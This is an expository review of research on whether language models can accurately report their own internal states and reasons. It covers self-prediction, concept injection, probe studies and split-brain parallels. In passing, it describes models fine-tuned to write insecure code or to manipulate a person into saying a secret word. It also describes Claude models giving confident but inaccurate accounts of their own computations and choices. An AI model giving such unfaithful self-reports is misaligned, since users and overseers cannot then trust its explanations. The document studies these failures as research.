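To create observers, the researchers trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of how Meta's Llama 3.1 70B behaves, and trained Llama on GPT-4o's behaviour. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. General ability can't explain both results, since each model predicted itself better than the other model did. More examples wouldn't have closed the gap either, because GPT-4o's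 accuracy about Llama levelled off at around 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, an older model, had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

The trained models also had some information about how likely their answers were. If a model names a cat 60 per cent of the time, a bear 30 per cent and a bat 10 per cent, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70 per cent of the time. On a task like this, training reduced Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while a model trained as an observer had an average error of 21.3. The training examples contained only single answers, without their probabilities.

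In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but didn't retrain it to predict itself. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by working out internally that it would write "Fuji" and then extracting the second letter. This would explain why the models failed on questions about longer answers, such as whether their film review would be favourable or what they would name a story's main character. A model can't compose a whole review internally before producing its first word.

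The models also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint, or a question such as "Are you sure?", would change their answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 per cent. This test is more relevant to reports of reasons than predicting the second letter of "Fuji" is, because it concerns what influences an answer.

### Describing a tendency learned in training

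In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in a particular way, using training examples that never described the behaviour, and then asked the models about themselves. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on openly available models. They trained one model to prefer gambles to safe rewards, another to write insecure code, and a third to manoeuvre a person into saying a secret word. They then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?"

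The model that preferred gambles described itself correctly every time, and the one that wrote insecure code did so in more than 80 per cent of its answers. The third model was correct in 56 to 72 per cent of its answers, depending on the secret word and the fine-tuning method.

Bozoukov and colleagues did not compare these models with an observer. An observer who read a few dozen of the risky choices could name the tendency, so the self-descriptions contain nothing that an informed observer would miss. But the models answered without any examples of their choices in the prompt, so something about the tendency itself must have influenced the answer.

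That influence may be simple. Bozoukov and colleagues found that adding one fixed pattern to the original model's activations reproduced nearly all the self-descriptions. If the pattern pushes a model towards risk in general, it could make the model both choose gambles and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. The patterns for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated, which suggests the models had not acquired a general ability to observe themselves. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* offers another explanation: the models' original training text may already have linked unsafe code with people's statements about writing it.

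### Comparing a model with its near twin

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* reports a stricter comparison. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so researchers can compare its probabilities for two sentences without asking it anything. They can also ask it which sentence is better English. If the model has access to its own knowledge of language, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's.

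But a model could pass this test just because the other model is very different. Similarly, predicting your own tastes better than a stranger does is easier than predicting them better than your identical twin does. The researchers therefore used 21 models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They measured how similar each pair of models was, then tested whether a model's judgments matched its own probabilities better than this similarity would predict.

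The correlation between a model's stated preferences and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and it was no higher than the correlation with a near twin's probabilities. The models had understood the question, since they usually identified the grammatical sentence correctly, whether measured by their answers or their probabilities. The researchers got the same result when they asked which of two words should come next, even for strings of random words, where there was no correct answer that could make all the models agree.

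These findings don't contradict Binder and colleagues' main result, because nobody had trained the 21 models to report on themselves, and Binder's models also did badly before training. But they do expose a weakness in its interpretation. GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies and had different training data, so Llama's advantage over GPT-4o might shrink or disappear if the observer were another version of Llama.

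Song and colleagues, three of whom also conducted the study of grammar, defend their stricter definition of introspection on practical grounds. They argue that introspection would be valuable because it could give developers information that an external evaluator could not get with as little computation. They cite Binder's experiment as evidence that larger, fine-tuned models have such an advantage. This seems generous by their own definition, because an observer who may prompt the model can learn the second letter of its answer by running it once, which takes about as much computation as asking for a prediction and is more accurate. Binder and colleagues concede that, for this reason, their tasks have no practical use.

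### Explaining internal workings

In most of these experiments, the models predicted or described their own outputs. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can learn to explain its internal computations, and whether it explains them better than another model with the same training does.

One task was to describe what a pattern in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B represented. For example, a pattern that appears when the model reads "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might represent city names. The researchers fed the pattern directly into each explaining model and scored its description out of 100 for agreement with a reference description. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 on its own patterns, compared with 70 for Qwen3-8B and 64 for a Llama model almost nine times its size. But two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B, an earlier version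 and one trained to follow instructions, both scored 77. The larger Llama also reached 74 when the researchers first trained a conversion between the two models' activations. The advantage seems to come from having similar activations rather than being the same model.

In another task, Qwen3-8B was given a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". A trained copy of Qwen correctly predicted whether and how the output would change in 64 per cent of cases, and a trained Llama did so in 54 per cent. Qwen without the training was correct in 5 per cent.

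The remaining task comes closest to a reason report. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, and the explaining model had to predict how the hint affected Qwen's answer. After training, Qwen was right 83 per cent of the time and Llama 58 per cent. Without training, Qwen scored 9 per cent. It predicted an effect in fewer than one case in ten, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint had an effect in about half.

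This looks inconsistent with Binder and colleagues' finding that models had no advantage in predicting how hints and follow-up questions would affect them. One possible reason is that Binder and colleagues compared Llama with a more capable observer, GPT-4o, whereas Li and colleagues compared two models of about the same size. A stronger observer, or one closely related to Qwen, might have narrowed the 25-point gap.

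### Recent models without special training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for a self-advantage in commercial and open models that they had not fine-tuned, including GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Their test, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks. A model must:

- predict a particular word of an answer it would give;
- predict how it would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length;
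- identify which of several similar prompts had produced a text it wrote;
- guess a secret word from clues that it wrote itself in another conversation.

On average, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. If there were no real advantage, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. The paper shows the gain in a chart but gives no figure for it in the text, so it is hard to say how much a user would benefit from asking the model itself.

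The baseline is also weaker than Binder's. The other models had no training on the behaviour of the model they were predicting, and Naphade and colleagues averaged these models' scores. A model could beat that average and still predict itself less accurately than the best observer does. One task hardly separates the models, because nearly all of them guessed the secret word more than 90 per cent of the time. A table of overall scores includes a row labelled "Self Introspection", which the caption doesn't define and whose average is lower than those of five of the ten named models. The result is suggestive but needs independent replication.

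Naphade and colleagues also report that when GPT-5.2 predicted the verdicts it would reach on ethical dilemmas after reasoning, its predictions matched those verdicts better than its immediate answers did. If it can do this reliably, it has some information about where a long chain of thought will lead. But the experiment compared the model's predictions with its own immediate answers, so it doesn't show that an observer would have done worse.

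### When the text gives the answer away

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel retested several claims that models can report their internal states without being trained to, in *Can LLMs Introspect?* In an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, a model saw sentences labelled 0 or 1 and had to label new ones. The labels came from measurements of the model's own activations, but those measurements tracked something obvious in the text, so success was weaker evidence than it seemed that the model could read its activations. One pair of sentences was "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and the same sentence with "hated" instead of "loved". A reader could label them by noticing which was cruel.

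The researchers removed this clue by shuffling the moral labels before deciding which feature of the activations to measure. The new labels still described the model's internal state but no longer related to morality. The model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common label. On another version of the task, a simple classifier that saw only the model's initial representation of the words did as well as the model.

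The researchers found the same problem in an experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. In that experiment, a model that knows Paris is the capital of France reads that the capital is Rome, then has to report how strongly it holds each belief. A classifier given only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", matched or beat the model's accuracy. In a retest of concept injection, models often reported an injected thought when the researchers had changed only the prompt.

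Aoki and colleagues also removed such clues, to test whether models can control their internal states. They told four models to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and gave them a score after each turn. The score measured something in the activations, such as how positive they were, but nothing in the conversation revealed what it measured. The models showed no reliable control. Some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and varied between models and types of sentence. A model might still be able to report a state that it can't control.

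*Can LLMs Introspect?* discusses the studies by Binder, Plunkett and Li and their colleagues without retesting them. It accepts that Binder's models have privileged access, and calls Plunkett's experiment the most carefully controlled positive result, but adds that an observer who could sample the model's choices could also estimate its decision weights. It attributes Li's result to a model already working with its own kind of activations, while another model has to learn to translate them. This explanation fits the scores of Llama's close relatives, but it is less obviously relevant to the hint task, where both models read ordinary text.

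The paper also requires an introspective report to come from a state that represents another of the model's states. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number gets too large could be accurate and still fail this requirement. So could a model that simulates its answer and reads off the second letter.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What the model reported | Trained for the task? | Observer | Model's advantage |
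|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Features of its short answers | Yes | A different model, trained on the same answers | 13 to 17 points |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether hints or challenges would sway it | Yes | A different model, trained on the same behaviour | None |
| *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* | Its preferences between sentences and words | No | Other models, adjusted for similarity | None |
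| Song and colleagues | Its temperature setting | No | Other models shown the same text | None |
| Li and colleagues | The effect of a hint | Yes | A different model with the same training | 25 points |
| Li and colleagues | What its activation patterns stood for | Yes | Close relatives with the same training | None |
| Naphade and colleagues | Its words and choices | No | Average of other models, untrained | Some, with no figure in the text |

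Apart from Naphade's result, the advantages in the table come from experiments in which researchers trained a model for the task and compared it with an unrelated model. In the two experiments that included a closely related model as the observer, the advantage disappeared. None of these studies gave a closely related model the hint task or Binder's prediction task, so the models may have succeeded on those tasks because the observers were too unlike them. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026) still describes privileged access in language models as debated, and names training a different explainer as the way to test for it in its own experiment.

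If a model explains its own behaviour better than unrelated models can, a user has reason to ask it, even if a sister model would do equally well. A developer may have a sister model and could use it to check the answers.

### How far to rely on the answer

If a model's reports about itself are more accurate than an observer's predictions, they contain information the observer lacked, but they aren't necessarily likely to be true. Llama beat GPT-4o by 17 points at predicting Llama's answers and was still wrong more than half the time. Its predictions about whether hints and challenges would sway it were right three times in four, but GPT-4o's were just as accurate. A user can use the difference in accuracy to choose which model to ask, but needs the accuracy itself to decide whether to believe the answer.

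Both figures apply only to the task that produced them and to models with the same training. Suppose Ruth mentions that she likes one of two jobs, the assistant recommends it, and she asks whether her remark made the difference. The closest comparison is the hint task, in which Qwen was 83 per cent accurate with special training and 9 per cent accurate without it. Ruth probably doesn't know whether her assistant has had such training. Her question is also about a recommendation several paragraphs long, and Binder's models could not predict features of their longer answers. The assistant's answer can still help her choose which details to change and test in a new conversation, even if she doesn't yet believe it.

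## Experiments on an AI model's internal states

Researchers can directly investigate which internal state, if any, a language model's report depends on, which comparing the model with an observer doesn't show. They can record the model's activations or change them without altering the text, so they know something about the internal state that they didn't learn from the report. Psychologists rarely have this advantage. The interviewer in the stocking study knew the order of the stockings, but not what was happening in any shopper's mind.

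In 2025, researchers at Anthropic inspected how one of their smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds two numbers, and found that its method differed from the one it reported. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, describes two parallel routes. For 36 + 59, one route estimates the sum while the other works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

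Carrying is a correct way to add, but the model used parallel routes instead. Its training text contains many descriptions of carrying and presumably none of those routes, so the explanation could have come from that text alone. A user who believed the model by default would have seen a correct sum and a sensible explanation, with no reason to doubt either.

### Planting a thought

Concept injection tests whether a model's reports ever depend on its internal states. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used the following procedure on nine Claude models:

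1. He recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread", and did the same for many other words. Subtracting the average for the other words left a pattern that stands for bread.
2. He told the model that he could inject thoughts into its activations.
3. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. From just before this question until the end of the answer, he added the bread pattern to one layer.
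4. In comparison trials, he asked the same question but added nothing.

The prompt never mentions bread, so an observer who reads only the prompt can't know what Lindsey injected. He counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent and the model named the concept, having said that it detected an injected concept before it used the word. The order matters because a model that wrote "bread" first, under the influence of the injection, could then have worked out from its own text what had happened.

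Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection layer and strength. The other models did worse. None of the publicly released models reported an injected thought in 100 comparison trials with no injection, though some unreleased versions trained to avoid refusing requests often gave false alarms.

Models usually missed weak injections, while strong ones could dominate the answer, as when a model injected with "dust" reported a speck of dust. Some concepts went unnoticed at strengths at which models detected others, and Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean remained calm.

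Lindsey tested whether injection simply made the model more likely to say yes by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. Yes answers did not increase. However, the model did need to be told what to look for. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept. The findings may therefore not extend to ordinary questions, such as why an assistant recommended a job, because the user doesn't tell the assistant which internal event to look for.

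### Four criteria

Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness if its description of an internal state meets four criteria. The first is accuracy. The second is grounding, which means that the description must depend causally on the state, so that it would change if the state did.

Comșa and Shanahan's definition includes only these two criteria. Lindsey's third criterion, internality, requires that the influence not pass through text the model has already written. This excludes a model that estimates its temperature setting from the style of its own sentence about elephants.

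The fourth criterion is metacognitive representation, which requires the model to register the state as its own before reporting it. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and complete the sentence with "love" without having registered anything about itself. Asking whether it detects an injected thought makes this less likely, since an impulse to say "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey accepts that this is only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that a general sensitivity to anomalies could explain such results.

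These criteria apply to each claim separately. Opus 4.1 often added details that Lindsey could not check, such as that an injected thought felt overly intense. One answer can therefore contain both a grounded report and an invented description, stated with equal confidence.

### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested whether noticing an injected concept and naming it depend on the same mechanism. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54 per cent of coherent answers and Llama in 32 per cent. Neither model named the correct concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer.

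"Apple" made up three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Both models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the injected content, their wrong guesses should have resembled it.

Lederman and Mahowald also changed how often the models named the injected concept, with much less effect on how often they detected the injection. When they replaced "Ok" in the model's earlier reply with the concept word, such as "Bread", correct naming rose more than detection did. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, Qwen detected it about as often but mentioned the concept much less, at least for injections in later layers. They conclude that a model names the concept correctly because the injection pushes it to talk about that concept,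 not because it recognises the concept.

They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a real signal that something is unusual is followed by a made-up explanation of what it is. Ruth could similarly be right that something put her off the job, and then name the commute because it is the obvious explanation. Her friend would be wrong to dismiss her whole answer, or to treat her confidence that something put her off as evidence that it was the commute.

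Some of Qwen's detection claims may not reflect even this limited awareness. At one of the settings where it performed best, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29 per cent of the time. It answered yes in 16 per cent of coherent answers when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than its detection rate, so a tendency to accept strange claims can't explain the whole result. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself.

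### Why models say no

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the ability to detect injected thoughts to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before this stage, Google's Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injected thought about as often when there was none as when there was one. They then tested OLMo 3.1, whose developers had published its successive versions. After training on example answers, the model still couldn't tell trials with an injection from trials without one, but it could after further training on pairs of better and worse answers.

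Post-training also seems to teach models to deny internal states they could report. When the researchers removed the pattern in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, its detection of injected concepts rose from about 11 to 64 per cent, with some increase in false alarms. The researchers found that parts of the later layers produce "no" as a default answer. An injection disturbs earlier layers, which can then suppress this default. Separate mechanisms, mostly in later layers, identify which concept was injected.

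Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar gap between a model's answers and its internal states. They injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed an earlier exchange, then removed the injection before asking the model whether a concept had been injected. It almost always answered no. But when the researchers converted the activations of its intermediate layers into word probabilities, "yes" became very likely after an injection, before falling sharply in the last few layers. The model answered much more accurately when the researchers gave it a document explaining how it might access its earlier states.

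| Model and condition | Reports a thought after injection | Reports a thought without injection | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, best setting | About 20% (and names it) | 0% | Lindsey |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer | 54% | 0% | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 32% | 0% | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Gemma 3 27B, before post-training | About 40% | 42% | Macar and colleagues |
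| Gemma 3 27B, after post-training | 11% | 0% | Macar and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal pattern removed | 64% | 7% | Macar and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, no document | 0.3% | 0.2% | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with document | 39.9% | 0.8% | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues |

The rates show how much a self-report can depend on training and on the question. They can't be used to rank the models, because the studies used different concepts, strengths and scoring. The last two rows, for example, give the probability the model assigned to "yes". Giving a model a document about introspection doesn't reliably improve its self-reports. It reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent, and Qwen did best with a vague question preceded by meaningless filler text.

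Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found more information about content than Lederman and Mahowald did. When Qwen chose from a list of nine concepts, its intermediate layers identified "programming" almost perfectly and "death" 89 per cent of the time in the best condition, but never identified "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can make a word more likely without the model recognising the injection. Both sides accept that traces of the content remain, so they disagree partly about what counts as knowing it.

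In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided questions of wording by changing the activations at one of ten positions in a text. The model had to output the position's label, or "none" if nothing had changed. Three models named the correct position in 44 to 66 per cent of altered trials, whereas guessing among the positions would be correct in 10 per cent. They correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89 per cent of unaltered trials.

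The researchers then looked at attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. One group of 32 heads influenced whether a model reported any change, while one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. Resetting the first group made the model answer "none" more often, even when the later heads still carried information about the position. Redirecting the later heads to a different position usually changed the answer to that position, though the effect was weaker in one model.

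When a model misses most injected concepts but rarely gives false alarms, its denials are much weaker evidence than its claims of detection. Suppose a researcher injects a concept in 50 of 100 trials, and the model reports 20 per cent of the injections with no false alarms. All 10 of its yes answers are right, but 40 of its 90 no answers are wrong. Someone who trusted the model's answers by default would learn a lot from a yes but little from a no.

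### How much self-knowledge does detection require?

A model might detect a disturbance only because the disturbance leaves an obvious trace. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* by disturbing the activations for one of nine sentences and asking OLMo 3 32B which one they had disturbed. They also trained a simple classifier to find the disturbed sentence from the model's activations.

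Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. By the end of pretraining, the model's answers were right 90 per cent of the time. But the classifier beat chance even when the network had random weights and had learned nothing. It was then right 37 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent when trained on shuffled labels.

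The structure of the network is therefore enough to spread a trace of the disturbance to later positions. A trained model still has to turn the trace into an answer, and the classifier's success doesn't prove that the model uses the same trace. The classifier's accuracy also fell from 90 to 38 per cent when the researchers injected the disturbance at a different layer. Even so, the result makes it risky to infer a general capacity for self-knowledge from this task, because a system could detect a disturbance without knowing how it normally produces its behaviour.

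### When the question changes the state

Concept injection is artificial, and Lindsey warns that its results may not carry over to states that arise naturally. Martorell and Bianchi studied such states in *Don't Ask* (2026), using 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. They developed probes to measure how happy, interested, focused or impulsive a model appeared from its activations. After each reply, they asked the model to rate itself on one of these qualities from 0 to 9, then removed the question so that it couldn't affect the rest of the conversation.

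As the conversations went on, the models' ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose on average, while the probes' scores for the same states fell. Ratings were only weakly related to the probe's score before the question, and more closely related to its score at the start of the answer. In the cases with a clear relation, the earlier score explained 2 per cent of the variation in ratings and the later score nearly 14 per cent.

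Asking the model to rate its feelings changed its activations. The probe's score after a rating question typically differed by about three standard deviations from its score at the start of the model's next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the model's last reply shifted the score just as far, so the effect wasn't specific to questions about feelings.

The probes may not measure anything that should be called happiness, but they passed two tests that didn't involve ratings. Adding a probe's pattern to the activations changed the tone of the replies as expected, and instructing the model to respond happily, for example, raised the corresponding probe's score. Adding the pattern also changed the ratings in most cases. The ratings were therefore partly grounded in the activations, but mainly in the activations after the question. They also weren't very specific, since a rating was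 most strongly related to the probe for the same state in only 9 of 32 cases.

Wundt had a similar worry about people. A person who reports on her mood may at least remember how she felt a moment ago. In these models, a rating can depend on a real internal state and still be weak evidence about the state that prompted the question. This is a particular problem when someone asks a model for its reasons. Ruth wants to know what produced the recommendation, but the answer may reflect a state that her question produced.

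### Representations available for report

Only some of a model's internal states seem to be available for report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for these states in Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of activation made the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to produce that word then or later. About 25 of these patterns are strongly active at any moment, and together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

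The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active just before it answered "Soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", it answered "Rugby". They also split fuller representations of such concepts into a part made up of word patterns and a much larger remainder. Swapping the first part made the new concept one of the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

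The same patterns can take part in reasoning. To complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model has to identify the animal. The pattern for "spider" appeared even though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer, and replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, this kind of swap produced the answer that matched the new pattern 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

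Other tasks didn't depend on these patterns. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

In another experiment, the model continued a text with lines of roughly equal length. It broke its own lines in about the right place, though no numbers appeared among the reportable patterns. When asked how long the lines were, it answered 46, and patterns for numbers appeared. Replacing the patterns for numbers in the forties with patterns for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65. Making the same replacement while the model continued the text didn't move the line breaks.

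The model's unaltered answer about line length was accurate, but it depended on a different representation from the one that determined where the model broke lines. Checking only the answer would not have revealed this. A self-report can be accurate and depend on an internal state while the behaviour it describes depends on something else.

### A parallel with conscious and unconscious belief?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the reportable patterns to global workspace theory, a theory of the human brain. It holds that many specialised processes run outside awareness, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace where other processes can use it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates conscious access by contrasting planning where to shop with adjusting one's posture. People can describe and deliberately control the planning,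 but they usually adjust their posture without noticing.

There is a real parallel if "conscious" means available for reasoning and report, which is one of the senses Block distinguished. The model has a small set of representations that it can report, use in several kinds of reasoning and, to some extent, call up when instructed. Much of what it does doesn't depend on them. Gurnee and colleagues selected these representations for their link to words, which partly explains their connection with report but not their role in reasoning.

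Gurnee and colleagues take no position on Block's other sense, which concerns whether there is something it is like to be in a state. They also point out differences from the brain. In the theory, separate processors compete for entry to the workspace and receive information back through loops, whereas a language model passes information forward through its layers for each word. The researchers found some competition among the patterns, but don't know whether it resembles the sudden, widespread brain activity that the theory associates with awareness.

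*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper. They included the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who had helped develop global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report that Anthropic's paper was still changing during their discussions, partly in response to their questions. The commentary was therefore part of the process that shaped the evidence.

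In the line-length example, the information guided the model's writing before it appeared among the reportable patterns, but the model could report it as soon as someone asked. The example therefore doesn't fit clearly on either side of the human division, though in a person, such a state would resemble a standing belief more than a repressed one. This gives some support to Crane's view that a state can guide behaviour without first being conscious, but only if a model's states are enough like beliefs for the comparison to hold. Searle would not accept the comparison, because he rejected Block's first sense of "conscious".

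Even if the parallel is close, it doesn't support making self-reports the default basis for explaining behaviour. As the line breaks show, a representation can be available for report without having produced the behaviour.

### From an internal state to a reason

Concept injection mainly tests what Nisbett and Wilson would call reports of contents, not reports of processes. A model that detected every injection and named every concept correctly might still be unable to report how it adds 36 and 59. To explain why it recommended a job, it would have to identify which of the many facts it was processing led to the recommendation, not just detect an unusual one.

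Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on explaining behaviour, because it concerns whether a model meant to say something. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But if he also injected the activation pattern for "bread" into the model at a point before the word appeared, it tended to accept the word as intentional. The model was evidently using its earlier activations, and not just the text, to judge whether the word was its own.

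That is better evidence of access than a plausible explanation would be, but the second answer was false, because Lindsey had written the word himself and planted a trace that made it look intended. The report was based on an internal state and was still wrong about who had produced the word. People in the experiment with the switched photographs also accepted a choice they hadn't made, though the experimenters had shown them only the wrong photograph and hadn't planted a false trace of an intention.

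Gurnee and colleagues found an even closer parallel. They first recorded which of two outcomes Sonnet 4.5 preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then began its answer with the option it had rejected. The model went on to argue for that option in 88 per cent of cases, but did so only 3 per cent of the time when they inserted a factual mistake or an obviously wrong choice for another person. Even so, its internal pattern for the word "but" was strongly active just after the rejected option, and far more active than when they inserted the preferred one. Pupil measurements suggest that people also register some switches they don't mention. The activity of one word's pattern is weak evidence that the model objected, but its defence of the option clearly didn't reflect the preference it had expressed before.

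Researchers could test a reason report directly by changing the cause of an answer and checking whether the explanation changed with it. In the spider example, they could ask the model which animal it had considered, both with and without the swap. If the model answered "ant" only when the swap had changed its answer to 6, the report would have followed the cause. They would also need to check that the swap hadn't simply made the model more likely to say "ant", the problem Lederman and Mahowald raised about injected concepts.

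For each model they had trained to choose for fictional characters, Atkinson and colleagues ranked the parts by how much they contributed to choosing. They then switched on only the most important parts and tested how the model reported its preferences. They also ranked the parts by how much they contributed to reporting and tested the model's choices in the same way. In models that reported their preferences accurately, 8 to 12 times fewer parts were enough to restore a given share of the behaviour on the other task. This is stronger evidence that choosing and reporting share a cause than the similarity between the two patterns alone, because the researchers controlled which parts were active.

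The method doesn't require anyone to understand the report, so developers might use it when they can't check what a model says. But the similarity scores of accurate and inaccurate models overlapped, and Atkinson and colleagues claim only to distinguish groups of models. They consider a high score good evidence that a model reports its preferences accurately, at least in their simple setting. A low score is less informative, because a model could produce an accurate description through a separate process. If Ruth's assistant scored low on this test, its explanation might still be true, but there would be no evidence that the explanation came from whatever produced the recommendation.

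## Clinical cases and AI incident investigations

Experiments with many participants, or many runs of a model, can estimate how often self-reports are wrong. A doctor or an incident investigator usually has only one patient or event to study, but a single case can still refute a universal claim. If one patient sincerely gives a reason that can't have produced her action, then sincere people don't always know why they acted. The doctor can also record what she said, how quickly she said it and whether she seemed to doubt it, which gives some idea of what the error is like from inside.

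A case can't show how common the error is, because researchers publish cases that are striking. Ten famous patients could have made an error that everyone makes daily or one that hardly anybody else makes.

### A divided brain

In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied people with severe epilepsy whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand and sees what lies on the opposite side of where the eyes are fixed. If a picture appears on the left of a screen too briefly for the eyes to move, only the right hemisphere sees it, and after the operation the picture can't be passed to the left hemisphere. Experimenters can therefore use a picture to prompt an action and know that the hemisphere answering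 their questions never saw it.

Their best-known trial involved a teenager known as P.S.:

1. P.S. looked at the centre of a screen. A chicken's claw flashed on the right, where only his left hemisphere could see it, and a snowy scene flashed on the left, where only his right hemisphere could.
2. The experimenters asked him to point to the pictures in front of him that went with what he had seen.
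3. With his right hand he pointed to a chicken, and with his left hand to a shovel.
4. They asked him why. He answered at once that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The patient had pointed to the shovel because of the snow. His speaking hemisphere knew about the claw and could see which pictures he was pointing to, and the chicken shed connected the claw to the shovel. His explanation for choosing the chicken was correct, but he gave the false explanation for the shovel just as readily, without saying that he was guessing.

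In a similar trial, experimenters flashed the word "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere. He stood up, and when they asked where he was going, he said he was going to get a Coke. If he then got one, he would have stated his intention correctly, but the wish for a Coke would still not have been why he stood up.

Gazzaniga concluded that everyone's left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which makes sense of whatever the person does. The argument is somewhat persuasive because the surgeons only removed a connection, so P.S. presumably already had the habit of inventing explanations.

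These patients were few and unusual. They had lived with epilepsy for years, which may have changed how their brains were organised, and P.S. understood far more language with his right hemisphere than most such patients do. He may also have learned after the operation to cover for actions that his speaking hemisphere hadn't started. These differences make it harder to generalise from their cases, but less so than it might seem, because people with intact brains also explained choices they hadn't made when an experimenter switched the photographs.

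A harder objection to answer is that an intact corpus callosum would normally have carried the information about the snow. The trial shows what a person may say when that information is missing, but not how often it is missing in other people. Even P.S. could usually move his eyes so that both hemispheres saw the same things, and he may therefore have explained most of his everyday choices correctly.

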